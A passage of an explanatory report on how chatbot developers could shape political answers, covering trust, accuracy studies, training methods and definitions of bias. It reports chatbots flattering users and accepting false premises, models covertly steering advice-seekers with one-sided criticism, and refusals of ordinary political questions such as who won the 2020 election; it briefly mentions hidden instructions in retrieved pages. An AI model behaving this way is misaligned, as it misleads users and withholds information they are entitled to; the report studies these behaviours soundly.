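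Flattery may also help chatbots persuade people of things they did not already believe. In the conversations Jones and colleagues examined, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. However, they did not assign it at random, so the chatbots may have flattered people who were already changing their minds.

### Memory and personalisation

Many people expect a chatbot that remembers its users to be more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, used their five-day experiment to test the effects of such personalisation. They randomly divided participants into three groups. In the first group, the chatbot remembered nothing from day to day. In the second, it received summaries of the earlier conversations, and in the third, it received a summary of a long questionnaire about the participant's life and personality.

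Participants noticed the personalisation, but it had little effect on trust. People with a personalised chatbot did not feel closer to it or think it more competent than people with one that did not retain earlier conversations. At the end, everyone received AI-written suggestions for unusual uses of a household object, some of them impossible. The three groups accepted about the same number of impossible suggestions. The group whose chatbot retained earlier conversations accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons and may be due to chance.

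After the first day, both personalised groups were less willing than the control group to follow the advice. The researchers suggest a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon may put people off. But the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet, so the instructions to personalise were probably the cause in that group.

Repetition made more difference. After five days, participants in all groups were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Comfort with asking people had also declined in the control and memory groups. This may matter more for a developer's influence than a small rise in trust, because someone who stops asking friends loses a source that could contradict the chatbot. But five days is a short time, and memories that accumulate over a year could have effects that this experiment could not detect.

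### Good experience on familiar questions

A resident who asks a chatbot about rent control has probably also used it for recipes and spreadsheets, where she could quickly see whether the cake rose or the formula worked. If the chatbot did well on those tasks, she may expect it to do equally well on housing policy, where nobody will tell her whether the answer was right.

Jones and colleagues' experiments come close to testing this. In the first two, each participant had five conversations with a chatbot, four about questions she felt confident answering and the last about the one she had been least sure of. The chatbot was right in all, half or none of the first four. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they accepted advice from the consistently right chatbot 67% of the time and from the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they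 accepted the consistently wrong chatbot's advice 48% of the time and the consistently right one's 38%, a difference the researchers do not regard as real. A good record also helped chatbots more than it helped human advisers.

People can therefore learn which chatbots deserve trust, but only if they find out when the answers are wrong. They rarely get such feedback on political questions, and a voter who relied on a slanted answer about a ballot measure may never learn that it was slanted. None of these experiments tested whether trust earned in one field, such as cooking, carries over to another, such as economics. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, a review of research on chatbot design, that it may, and that someone who catches a chatbot's mistakes in her own profession may still believe it about subjects she cannot check.

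### When people distrust AI

Jones and colleagues cite psychological research from before chatbots became popular, which found that people sometimes trusted computers less than was rational ("algorithm aversion", 2015) and sometimes trusted them too much ("algorithm appreciation", 2019). *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that only 12% of people in the nine-country survey were comfortable with news made entirely by AI. Many people evidently accept a chatbot's answer to their own question but don't want a newspaper to replace its reporters with AI. People also pay some attention to the reasons an AI system gives. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice from a system that justified it badly.

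People who distrust a chatbot don't always rely on it less. In the experiment on health questions in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, warnings about the risks of chatbots clearly lowered people's trust. But their confidence in their decisions about whether to rely on the answers stayed high, and did not differ significantly from the confidence of people who saw no warning. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed what people thought of a flattering chatbot but not its effect on them. In the flood-barrier experiment, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI thought the assistant was less competent than others did, but followed it more.

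### How often people check

People who check a chatbot's answers against the sources can rely on it without trusting it. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* presents the 44% of users who trust chatbot news and the 4% who regularly click through to original sources as if both figures described the same group of people. A reader could easily conclude that 96% of users hardly ever click through.

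But the 4% is a share of all respondents, and only 9% of respondents in the 27 countries concerned use chatbots for news. The share among users is therefore 4 / 9, or about 44%, close to Tobitt's figure. Because both percentages are rounded, the true share could be from 37% to 53%. The remaining users include people who click occasionally as well as those who never do.

Among people who click through from chatbots, 51% want more detail, compared with 59% of those who click from search engines and 60% from social media. Chatbot users are more likely to want to verify the news or find out about its source, so some of them evidently have doubts.

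These figures are self-reported, and *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* cites research in which users rarely checked answers systematically. Tools meant to encourage caution can also discourage checking. One of the uncertainty displays in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, possibly because they relied on the AI's estimate instead.

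Opening the sources a chatbot cites is also better for catching errors than for catching slant. If the resident opens a study that a chatbot cites against rent control, she can find out whether it exists and supports the claim, but not which other studies the answer left out.

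## How accurate are the answers?

Accuracy depends heavily on the kind of question. In February 2026, the best chatbots correctly answered more than 90% of multiple-choice questions about the day's news. In a test published in May 2026, about 30% of longer answers, mostly on public affairs, contained a factual error. Developers replace their models every few months, so results from 2025 mostly describe older models than people use now.

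### News

Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 chatbot answers for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. They rated the answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, added opinion and whether opinion was clearly separate from fact. In late May and early June 2025, the broadcasters put 30 common questions, such as "Is Trump starting a trade war?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and the AI search service Perplexity. At the BBC, ChatGPT used GPT-4o and Gemini used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

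They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%). Typically, the cited page did not support the claim, or the chatbot cited nothing. Significant factual errors were less common (20%), and 14% of answers lacked context that a non-expert would need. Gemini raised the overall rate a good deal, because 76% of its answers had a significant problem, mostly with sourcing. The rate for the other three chatbots together was about 34%. All four had similar rates of factual error, between 18% and 22%.

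Many of the errors came from old information. Weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named him as the current pope at least once, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Not counting sourcing problems, journalists found significant problems in 48% of answers about the trade war but only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

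Broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, so they are not neutral judges. They also asked the chatbots to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Ordinary users rarely do this, and it may have increased the number of sourcing problems. Even so, the share of answers with a significant problem in the BBC's own tests fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% six months later. The EBU does not seem to have repeated the study in 2026, since Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a trade report from July, still cites the 2025 figures.

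Two other teams tested newer models in 2026. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots 2,100 questions about BBC stories in six languages, usually within a day of publication. Each question had five possible answers and was about one detail, such as the city that would host a round of peace talks. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, published in May, covers 12,542 open-ended answers on politics, foreign affairs, the economy and everyday subjects. Its AI judges, which agreed with a panel of human experts 86% of the time, found at least one factual error in about 30% of the answers.

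| Chatbot | Correct answers (Suzgun and colleagues) | Answers with a factual error (Forum AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 95.6% (Gemini 3 Flash), 93.7% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 25% |
| Grok | 95.0% (Grok 4) | 43% |
| Claude | 90.4% (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) | 41% |
| ChatGPT | 85.0% (GPT-5) | 9% |

ChatGPT ranked last in the first test but top in the second. The versions differed, since Forum AI's examples include the newer GPT-5.5. The BBC also restricts AI companies' access to its site. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and GPT-5 in 0.2%, so GPT-5 had to find the same details elsewhere.

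The two tests also count errors differently. If each statement a chatbot makes has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with five statements has about a 10% chance of containing an error (1 − 0.98⁵), and an answer with twenty has about a 33% chance. A chatbot that writes long answers will therefore do worse in Forum AI's test than one that writes short answers with the same error rate per statement. Multiple choice, by contrast, makes questions easier. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options from one day's questions, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points on average.

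More than 70% of the errors in the test came from retrieval. The chatbot either found nothing relevant or answered from a page on the same subject that gave different facts. This happened most often in Hindi, where accuracy averaged 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. For example, a BBC story in Hindi reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but one model found an English-language page with a figure of 10–12% and answered 10%.

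### Elections and false claims

Forum AI's results were somewhat worse for elections. Nearly 36% of answers about them contained a factual error, as did nearly 52% of Grok's, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Some of the errors could affect someone's vote. For example, Gemini said that some health insurance premiums in Arkansas were rising by at least 65%, when the approved average increase was about 22%. Others probably wouldn't, such as Claude attributing remarks about campaign strategy to the wrong member of the Grijalva family.

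There is less evidence on voting procedure, where a wrong date or rule could keep someone from voting. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked its models more than 600 questions about the midterms, including how and when to vote. Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 95%, but Anthropic did not measure how often the answers were right. Searching matters a great deal, since the models in Suzgun and colleagues' test got only 51% to 61% right without it.

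The British fact-checking charity Full Fact checked chatbots' answers for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from a project that began in 2026. Its staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions, including one about voter identification, every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive civic topics. But some chatbots presented outdated rules as current, or rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

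Users often get facts wrong, and a chatbot may go along with the mistake. Suzgun and colleagues altered one detail in questions about North American news, for example by attributing a statement to the wrong person. The accuracy of four leading models fell from 88–96% to between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4). Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but gave the right answer only 55% of the time, so spotting the error was not always enough.

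Chatbots did better with well-known falsehoods in July 2026. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude 30 questions about false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). The chatbots corrected the falsehood about three-quarters of the time. Journalists and fact-checkers write about such stories, so a chatbot that searches the web can find a correction. Nobody had published a correction of the details that Suzgun and colleagues invented, and a false rumour about a city's rent control measure would probably be more like those details. Published corrections don't always help, though. Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several models gave misinformation about false claims both before and after it published articles on them.

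Older NewsGuard tests show how much a chatbot's willingness to answer affects its error rate. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), the share of replies with false information rose from 18% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. Over the same period, the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, according to the EBU. In 2024 they were therefore wrong on 18 / 69 = 26% of the questions they answered. At that rate, answering every question would have raised the total from 18% to 26%, which is about half of the actual increase.

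### Compared with search engines

A chatbot's error rate doesn't show whether people would be better informed without chatbots, because search engines also lead people to false claims. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, is the best test of this for politics. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues asked people to look into political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine.

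The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which researchers asked 2,858 people in the United Kingdom how far they believed true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines. Participants then researched two of these topics and rated the claims again. Their knowledge improved by almost exactly the same amount with a chatbot as with a search engine. This result applies to ordinary chatbots available by September 2025, since chatbots built to persuade tend to be less accurate. Participants may also have read more carefully than someone with an idle question, because the researchers had asked them to research the topics.

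NPR made a similar comparison with four search engines. It counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically, and a chatbot's answer as a failure if it did not challenge the falsehood at all. By this standard, chatbots failed less often than search results. The AI summaries above the links failed more often than the links themselves. Google's summaries corrected the falsehood in most cases, but those of Microsoft's Bing mostly did not. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context. NPR also cites research from Washington University in St. Louis, which found that about one in nine claims in Google's summaries were not supported by the sources listed.

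*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports the most informative recent experiment on health questions. The researchers gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and asked what was wrong and what to do. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any other source they liked.

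On their own, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, according to Reuters (2026). People who used the models did so in only about a third of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44%, according to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*. They did no better than people using other sources. The models evidently had most of the medical knowledge needed, but users did not get it from them. People may have left out important symptoms or overlooked the right suggestion among several wrong ones. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details than these three, which date from 2024. Only experiments with real users can measure such an improvement, because a model's exam results would not show it.

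### Average accuracy and calibrated trust

Haner reports that in Pew's August 2026 survey, 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots said they come across inaccurate information there at least sometimes. This is a share of people, not of answers, so the error rate could still be quite low. If one answer in twenty contained an obvious mistake, someone who read fifty answers would see two or three. People also can't report mistakes they missed, and some may count a true statement as inaccurate because they disagree with it.

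People who know that chatbots make mistakes still need to know when to doubt them. Their trust is calibrated if they trust an answer more when it is more likely to be right. Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time on common questions and 70% of the time on breaking news. If a user asks it 90 common questions and 10 about breaking news, it will on average answer 85.5 + 7 = 92.5 of the 100 correctly.

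Suppose also that the user knows this average and trusts every answer equally. She then expects fewer than one of the ten breaking news answers to be wrong, but about three are. If she has time to check ten answers, she will find about three errors by checking the breaking news answers, compared with an average of 0.75 if she picks ten at random.

Improvements can make this problem worse. If the developer raises accuracy on common questions to 98% and leaves breaking news at 70%, the average rises to 95.2%. A user whose trust follows the average will believe answers about breaking news more than before, though those answers are no more reliable.

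The gap in this example is realistic. Forum AI found factual errors in 26% of answers to questions of lasting interest and 44% of answers about breaking news, according to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*. Users get little help in spotting these errors. The EBU's journalists complained that chatbots wrote with the same confidence whether or not they were right, and the chatbots declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. The EBU cites OpenAI researchers' explanation that training and tests reward a model for guessing rather than admitting doubt.

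In a September 2025 survey of British adults by the consumer organisation Which?, about half of AI users, and two-thirds of frequent users, trusted the information at least to a reasonable extent. Good answers to routine questions may explain some of that trust, but a developer could slant its chatbot's answers about one ballot measure without noticeably changing the chatbot's overall accuracy. If one question in 200 were about the measure and all the answers to those questions were misleading, overall accuracy would fall by at most half a percentage point.

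### Omission and emphasis

An answer can mislead without containing any errors. Suppose the resident asks whether rent control works, and the chatbot accurately describes three studies in which it reduced construction but leaves out three equally good ones in which it helped tenants stay in their homes. A fact-checker who checks each sentence will find nothing wrong. The multiple-choice questions in Suzgun and colleagues' test can't detect such omissions, since each tests a single detail. The EBU's rating for context can, but only if the journalist knows what is missing and considers it important.

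Emphasis is just as hard to test. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) counted what search engines and two chatbots, Copilot and ChatGPT (then running on GPT-4o), mentioned in response to neutral questions before the 2024 elections. When asked which issues mattered in the American election, the chatbots brought up topics that mainly concerned Republican voters almost twice as often as those that mainly concerned Democrats. This result comes from only 77 answers by models that are now old, but it shows how answers can favour one party's concerns without making a false claim.

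To call such a pattern a bias, researchers must decide how often each party or topic *should* come up. Damião and colleagues compared mentions with an equal split, past election results, polls and news coverage. Each standard is defensible, but they conflict. An equal split gives a tiny party as much attention as the governing party, while past results give a fast-growing party almost none.

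## How can a developer change what a chatbot says?

A developer can retrain the model or change what it is given during a conversation, such as the system prompt or search results. Retraining is slower and more expensive, but it affects every product built on the model. A change to the system prompt or search results can take effect the same day. Most of these methods can also produce a slant that nobody intended.

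### Training text

A developer that wanted its chatbot to oppose rent control could remove tenants' forums from the training text or repeat economists' papers in it. Choosing text is a crude method, though, because each document affects the chatbot's answers on many subjects and the training text is enormous.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) studied the published training text of three models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. It sampled between about 175,000 and 474,000 documents from each of four collections and used two language models to label them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 5% of the documents leaned left or right, and left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one. The true ratio may be higher, because the labelling models often mistook left-leaning text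 for neutral. A separate check, based on the known leanings of news outlets, also found a left-leaning imbalance in three of the four collections.

The teams behind these collections filtered their text differently, but all four collections leaned the same way as each other on each of eight policy issues, such as welfare and migration. Filtering apparently changed how strongly the text leaned on some issues, but not the direction. A developer that selected documents for their politics might have a larger effect, but the researchers did not test this.

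Good text can also be expensive. Sadeddine and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's licence to use News Corp's articles costs $250 million over five years. They add that developers rarely disclose all their training data, although the European Union's AI Act requires them to publish some information about it.

### Example answers

Post-training usually begins with example answers, which the model learns to imitate. OLMo 3's examples take up about 3 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of its main text collection, so a few employees could add or rewrite the answers on one topic. Ceron and colleagues found that 2.6% of these examples leaned left or right, and that left-leaning examples outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than six to one.

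Researchers disagree about how much slant comes from this stage. Most used to blame the original text. In 2023, for example, Feng and colleagues found that the slant of a model's training text predicted how it behaved on contested topics. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, challenged this view by comparing seven models before and after post-training. They gave each model descriptions of conflicts between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles and the order of the options, and measured the probability each model gave each option.

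Before post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favoured China with a probability of about 46%, which was indistinguishable from an even split. Afterwards, the probability was about 95%. Six of the seven models moved in the direction their developer's home country would suggest. All three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. However, a split at least this lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight, and only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. The models were also small, and a multiple-choice question may fail to reveal a lean that a model already had before post-training.

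Ceron and colleagues found more continuity, with OLMo 3 leaning the same way on policy issues before and after post-training. Post-training mostly made the leans stronger. Across the eight issues, the stance of the training text correlated closely with the stance of the models' answers (0.88 on average, where 1 is the maximum). This does not prove that the text caused the answers. It also does not measure how much post-training strengthens the leans, because a correlation stays the same if every lean doubles in strength.

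The two results are compatible if models get their leans on domestic policy largely from the original text and their leans on international disputes largely from post-training. Differences between the tests could also explain the discrepancy. Either way, example answers give a developer far more influence per document than the original text does.

### Preference judgements

In the next step, raters compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A reward model learns from these choices to give each answer a score. Suppose that answer A emphasises that rent control discourages building, answer B emphasises that it helps tenants stay in their homes, and their scores are rA and rB. The usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers A is

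P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If 62% of judgements favour A, the gap between the scores is ln(0.62 / 0.38) = 0.49.

The developer then trains the model to produce answers with high scores. A model that pursues the score alone can end up writing strange text that happens to score well, so the training includes a penalty, of strength b, for moving away from the original model. Let p₀ be the share of A answers before training and p the share afterwards. Training looks for the p that maximises

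p·rA + (1 − p)·rB − b·[p·ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

The first two terms are the average score. The expression in square brackets, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the distance from the original model. Setting the derivative to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × exp((rA − rB)/b)

Training therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(gap/b). With a gap of 0.49, the results are:

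| Penalty b | Odds multiplied by | Share of A, starting from 50% | Share of A, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 62% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 73% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 134 | 99% | 94% |

If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, setting b = 1 makes it reproduce the raters' split. With b = 0.1, almost every user gets answer A, even though 38% of the judgements favoured B. At that setting, an answer preferred in 51% of judgements would go to 60% of users. A mild preference that raters happen to share can thus become a nearly uniform answer for millions of people, without anyone telling the raters to consider politics.

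The calculation is much simpler than real training. It gives each answer a single score, as if all raters had the same mild preference. The gap between the two scores would be the same if 62% of raters were landlords who always chose A and 38% were tenants who always chose B. Real answers also differ in length, clarity and tone, so a rater may prefer A because it is better written. The reward model may then learn to favour good writing or, wrongly, A's side of the argument. Developers also combine many goals and usually stop training before it reaches the optimum, so real shifts may be smaller than those in the table.

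OLMo 3's developers used direct preference optimisation, which relies on the same mathematics but trains the model on the pairs without a separate reward model. In their preference data, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 4.5 to one. Ceron and colleagues did not establish how much of the model's political lean came from that imbalance.

### Written rules

A developer can also write down how it wants the chatbot to answer and have a model judge answers against that text. Anthropic uses its constitution to produce example conversations for training, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026), and to rank alternative answers, according to Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026).

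Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a related method called character training. The company's staff write descriptions of traits in the first person, and training rewards answers that come closer to them. One trait reads, "I do not generate rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views". Changes are cheap with this method because a developer can rewrite one sentence and have a model judge thousands of answers by the new wording, without hiring raters.

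How precisely the rules control answers depends on how they are written. Anthropic's earlier constitution listed separate rules, while the 2026 version gives reasons for its principles. Yuval Shany describes the new version as mostly broad standards rather than clear-cut rules (University of Oxford, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). A standard can guide the model in unforeseen situations, but the developer has less control over how the model applies it.

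OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) forbids models to pursue an agenda of their own, including by using selective emphasis or concealing relevant facts. It says that by default they should take no side on moral questions such as euthanasia, but should condemn slavery and genocide. On disputed subjects, they should give each view attention in proportion to how widely people accept it and how well the evidence supports it. These criteria can conflict. If most residents of a city favour rent control and most economists oppose it, someone at OpenAI, or the model itself, has to decide which criterion matters more.

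OpenAI has since updated the document, most recently on 18 August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The changes listed there since October 2025 mainly concern teenagers, false premises in users' questions, and models' descriptions of their own abilities. None of them changes the rules on objectivity.

Outsiders can read both companies' rules but cannot see exactly how training applies them. OpenAI acknowledges that its public text may omit details. Claude's constitution covers the models that Anthropic offers to the general public, and some of Anthropic's specialised models do not fully fit it. OpenAI's rules usually describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so a difference between the rules and a model's current behaviour may be temporary.

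### How strongly a model presses its view

Two models may pick the same side of a question but differ in how hard they push users towards it. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, tested six recent models on 220 questions with no correct answer, 50 of them about public policy. They first forced each model to pick a side. Then, in new conversations, a user who leaned one way asked the model to argue for that side, help think the question through, or give advice on a decision.

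All six models argued equally well for either side when asked to. They differed when users wanted help thinking through policy questions. GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral 14B and Qwen3.8-27B mostly went along with the side the user leaned towards, while Grok 4.6 pushed towards the side it had picked. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies. Because every model could argue both sides, the researchers attribute these differences to training, whether or not the developers intended them.

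A model that gave no opinion could still have a lean. When forced to choose, Muse Glimmer took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions, compared with 4% for Claude Sonnet 5.

Across all subjects, when the models helped users think through a question, they gave one-sided criticism of the user's position in 46% of replies if they had picked the opposite side, and in 16% if they had picked the same side. In 85% of the critical replies, the model did not disclose a view of its own. A chatbot can therefore pass a test of whether it will argue both sides and still steer people who ask for advice.

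Language models scored the replies in this study, and the researchers used only one English template for each type of request. Every user also stated a leaning, so the results may not apply to a resident who asks whether rent control works without stating one.

### Changes that need no retraining

The system prompt is the quickest way to change answers across a whole app. Anthropic includes instructions on political balance in Claude's system prompt as well as in its training. The company reports that the prompt can make a "substantial difference", but that Claude may still depart from it. Anthropic publishes the prompt's exact wording. OpenAI has promised never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages in ChatGPT, but users usually cannot check.

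Businesses that build on these models can further change what they say. In one Model Spec example, a business instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI notes that the service's users may not know about the instruction. Anthropic also lets businesses configure Claude to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy.

Retrieval lets a developer influence answers by choosing which sources the model sees. Suppose a search finds 40 pages about rent control and the program passes five to the model. If the ranking favours landlords' associations, even an accurate summary of the five can be one-sided, and the user won't see links to the other 35. The developer has less control over the wording, which depends on the pages and the model. Site owners could hide instructions to the model in their pages, but OpenAI tells its models to treat retrieved text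 as information, not instructions, by default.

A developer can also make a chatbot refuse to discuss a subject. In its rules, OpenAI describes refusing to discuss a polarising topic as a form of agenda in itself, and gives an evasive answer about the Tiananmen Square massacre as an example of what to avoid. In November 2025, Anthropic tested models with pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. An overall rate can hide a slant, since a chatbot that refuses 9% of requests from each side has the same rate as one that refuses 18% from one side and none from the other. A user whose request is refused cannot tell whether the chatbot would have answered the equivalent request from the other side.

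A chatbot's memory of its users could allow the most precise targeting, because the chatbot could give tenants and landlords different answers. OpenAI's rules forbid this kind of slant unless a user explicitly asks for a one-sided answer. If ChatGPT remembers that a user owns two flats, it may use examples about landlords but should not change its account of the evidence. Researchers who test a chatbot from new accounts would miss any slant that depends on memory.

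The developer can also choose which model answers. In October 2025, OpenAI described a system that sends sensitive parts of conversations, such as those where a user seems acutely distressed, to models that handle them better. In principle, a developer could send questions about a ballot measure to a model with different training in the same way.

### How the methods compare

Developers publish little about what each kind of change costs or which employees can make it, so most entries on speed, cost and staff in this table are estimates based on the work involved.

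| Method | Precision | Speed | Cost | Who can do it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Low, since it affects many subjects | Months | Very high | Staff who collect and filter text | Little, apart from summaries that the law requires |
| Example answers | High on the topics they cover | Days to weeks | Low to moderate | Post-training staff | Almost nothing, unless the developer publishes them |
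| Preference judgements | Moderate | Weeks | Moderate, or lower with AI raters | Post-training staff, and raters without meaning to | Almost nothing, unless the developer publishes them |
| Written rules | Depends on the wording | Weeks to months | Low to write, higher to train | A cross-department group at OpenAI, a few lead authors at Anthropic | The text, if published, but not how training uses it |
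| System prompt | High for simple instructions | Minutes to hours | Very low | Anyone with permission to edit it | The text, if published or leaked |
| Retrieval | High for sources, low for wording | Hours to days | Low, apart from licences | Staff who run search | Cited pages, but not those left out |
| Refusals | High by topic | Hours with a filter, weeks with training | Low | Safety and policy staff | Single refusals, but not the overall pattern |
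| Memory | Very high, down to one person | Days | Low once the feature exists | Product staff | Almost nothing about other people's answers |

Changing the system prompt requires the least cooperation, since a single employee with the right permission might be able to do it. Retraining the model involves more people, who could object or tell a journalist, but its results are harder for outsiders to trace.

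Frequent updates make a deliberate change harder to spot. OpenAI's release notes list five changes to its "Instant" chat models between 22 January and 28 May 2026, and the company described most of them as improvements to tone or quality. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, it updated the model behind ChatGPT's paid plans again on 24 November, without explaining in the entry what changed.

### The limits of control

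Training a model to change one behaviour can change others. In June 2025, OpenAI released a version of o4-mini that was meant to improve the length of answers, but withdrew it in less than a week because its monitoring tools had detected more flagged content. OpenAI also warns that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. For example, a model rewarded for criticising rent control might start to criticise all housing regulation, which users would be more likely to notice.

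Ceron and colleagues cite earlier attempts to move models to the right, which changed their political lean only slightly. They also cite a 2026 study by Weeber and colleagues, in which changing a model's lean in one language also affected its answers in others. A developer that tried to influence one country's voters might therefore also change what its chatbot tells people elsewhere.

A more direct method is to alter the model's internal activity, but this can damage its answers. In three models, Pradhan and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that indicated whether the user agreed with the side the model had picked. Altering this activity while the models were writing reversed the advice of two of them. At full strength, however, the change garbled about half of Ministral's replies. At half strength, 96% of its replies were usable, but the effect on the advice was smaller.

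A slant may also vary with the wording and language of the question. Bladon and Bent asked both which country had acted more justifiably and which had acted less justifiably, so a model with a consistent preference should have switched its answer. Only 31 of their 79 scenarios produced this switch in at least 70% of the combinations of model and language. Qwen's probability of favouring China was about 95% in English but 87% in Chinese. Mistral, a French model, favoured France only when asked in French, but this comparison is less reliable because in English it gave most of its probability to replies other than the two options.

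It would also be hard to train a chatbot to deny well-documented facts. Suppose a model gives a certain false answer once in a million times. If raters preferred that answer 62% of the time, training with b = 0.1 would raise its frequency to only about once in 7,500. A stronger preference could in theory raise it much further, but raters can reward an answer only if they see it, so the developer would probably have to write examples of the falsehood. The developer would also have to deal with related facts. If the chatbot denied that the council had passed rent control, a user could ask about the vote count or the new limit on rents, and a web search could bring up news reports of the decision.

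Selective emphasis avoids most of these problems. The training text contains accurate statements against rent control, and the model already produces them, so a developer only has to make the model give them more often or put them first. A developer can slant an answer more easily by choosing which facts the chatbot gives than by making it deny facts.

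## Do today's chatbots take political sides?

Most language models score left of centre on political questionnaires. When a research team pressed two of them to name a candidate in American elections, OpenAI's model nearly always chose the Democrat and xAI's usually chose the Republican. But people who ask ChatGPT how to vote hardly ever get a name, and some models mainly argue for whatever the user already favours. Whether these results show bias depends on what counts as an unbiased answer.

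### Five meanings of "unbiased"

Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias. Its test checks whether a model gives both sides equally good help. For example, an essay in favour of rent control and an essay against it should be equally detailed and use equally strong evidence. A chatbot could pass this test and still favour one side whenever someone asks for advice. And if the evidence favours one side, the chatbot could make the essays equal only by overstating the weaker case.

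Anthropic also wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair. Researchers can test this by asking Democrats and Republicans whether it is, without having to define balance themselves. But people may not notice bias in their own favour, as Cheng and colleagues' experiment on flattery suggests. Someone who believes a false rumour may also consider any correction unfair.

OpenAI's rules tell models to give better-supported views more attention, so they partly define an unbiased answer as one that agrees with the evidence. Evidence can show whether rent control reduces building, but not how much a voter should value new flats over the security of existing tenants. A chatbot may also look biased because of the sources it cites, even if it chooses them purely for their reliability. Damião and colleagues note that media raters class many widely trusted American news outlets as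 left-leaning.

A chatbot can also decline to take a side. The American think tank Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots, and Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer (*Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*). A chatbot built to avoid politics may also withhold facts. *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* (Molloy, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the chatbot in Google's search engine would not tell users in the United States who had won that election, though it named Joe Biden when journalists asked from other countries. Google called the refusals a technical gap.

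Some researchers think a chatbot should follow the user on questions of value. Pradhan and colleagues cite an argument by Milli and colleagues that a model fails on such questions when its position replaces the user's. The objection is that a user whose chatbot always agrees becomes more confident without hearing any new arguments. This standard also conflicts with the evidence standard, under which a landlord and a tenant who ask the same question about rent control should get the same account of the research. A chatbot that follows the user may give them opposite accounts.

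### Developers' tests of their own models

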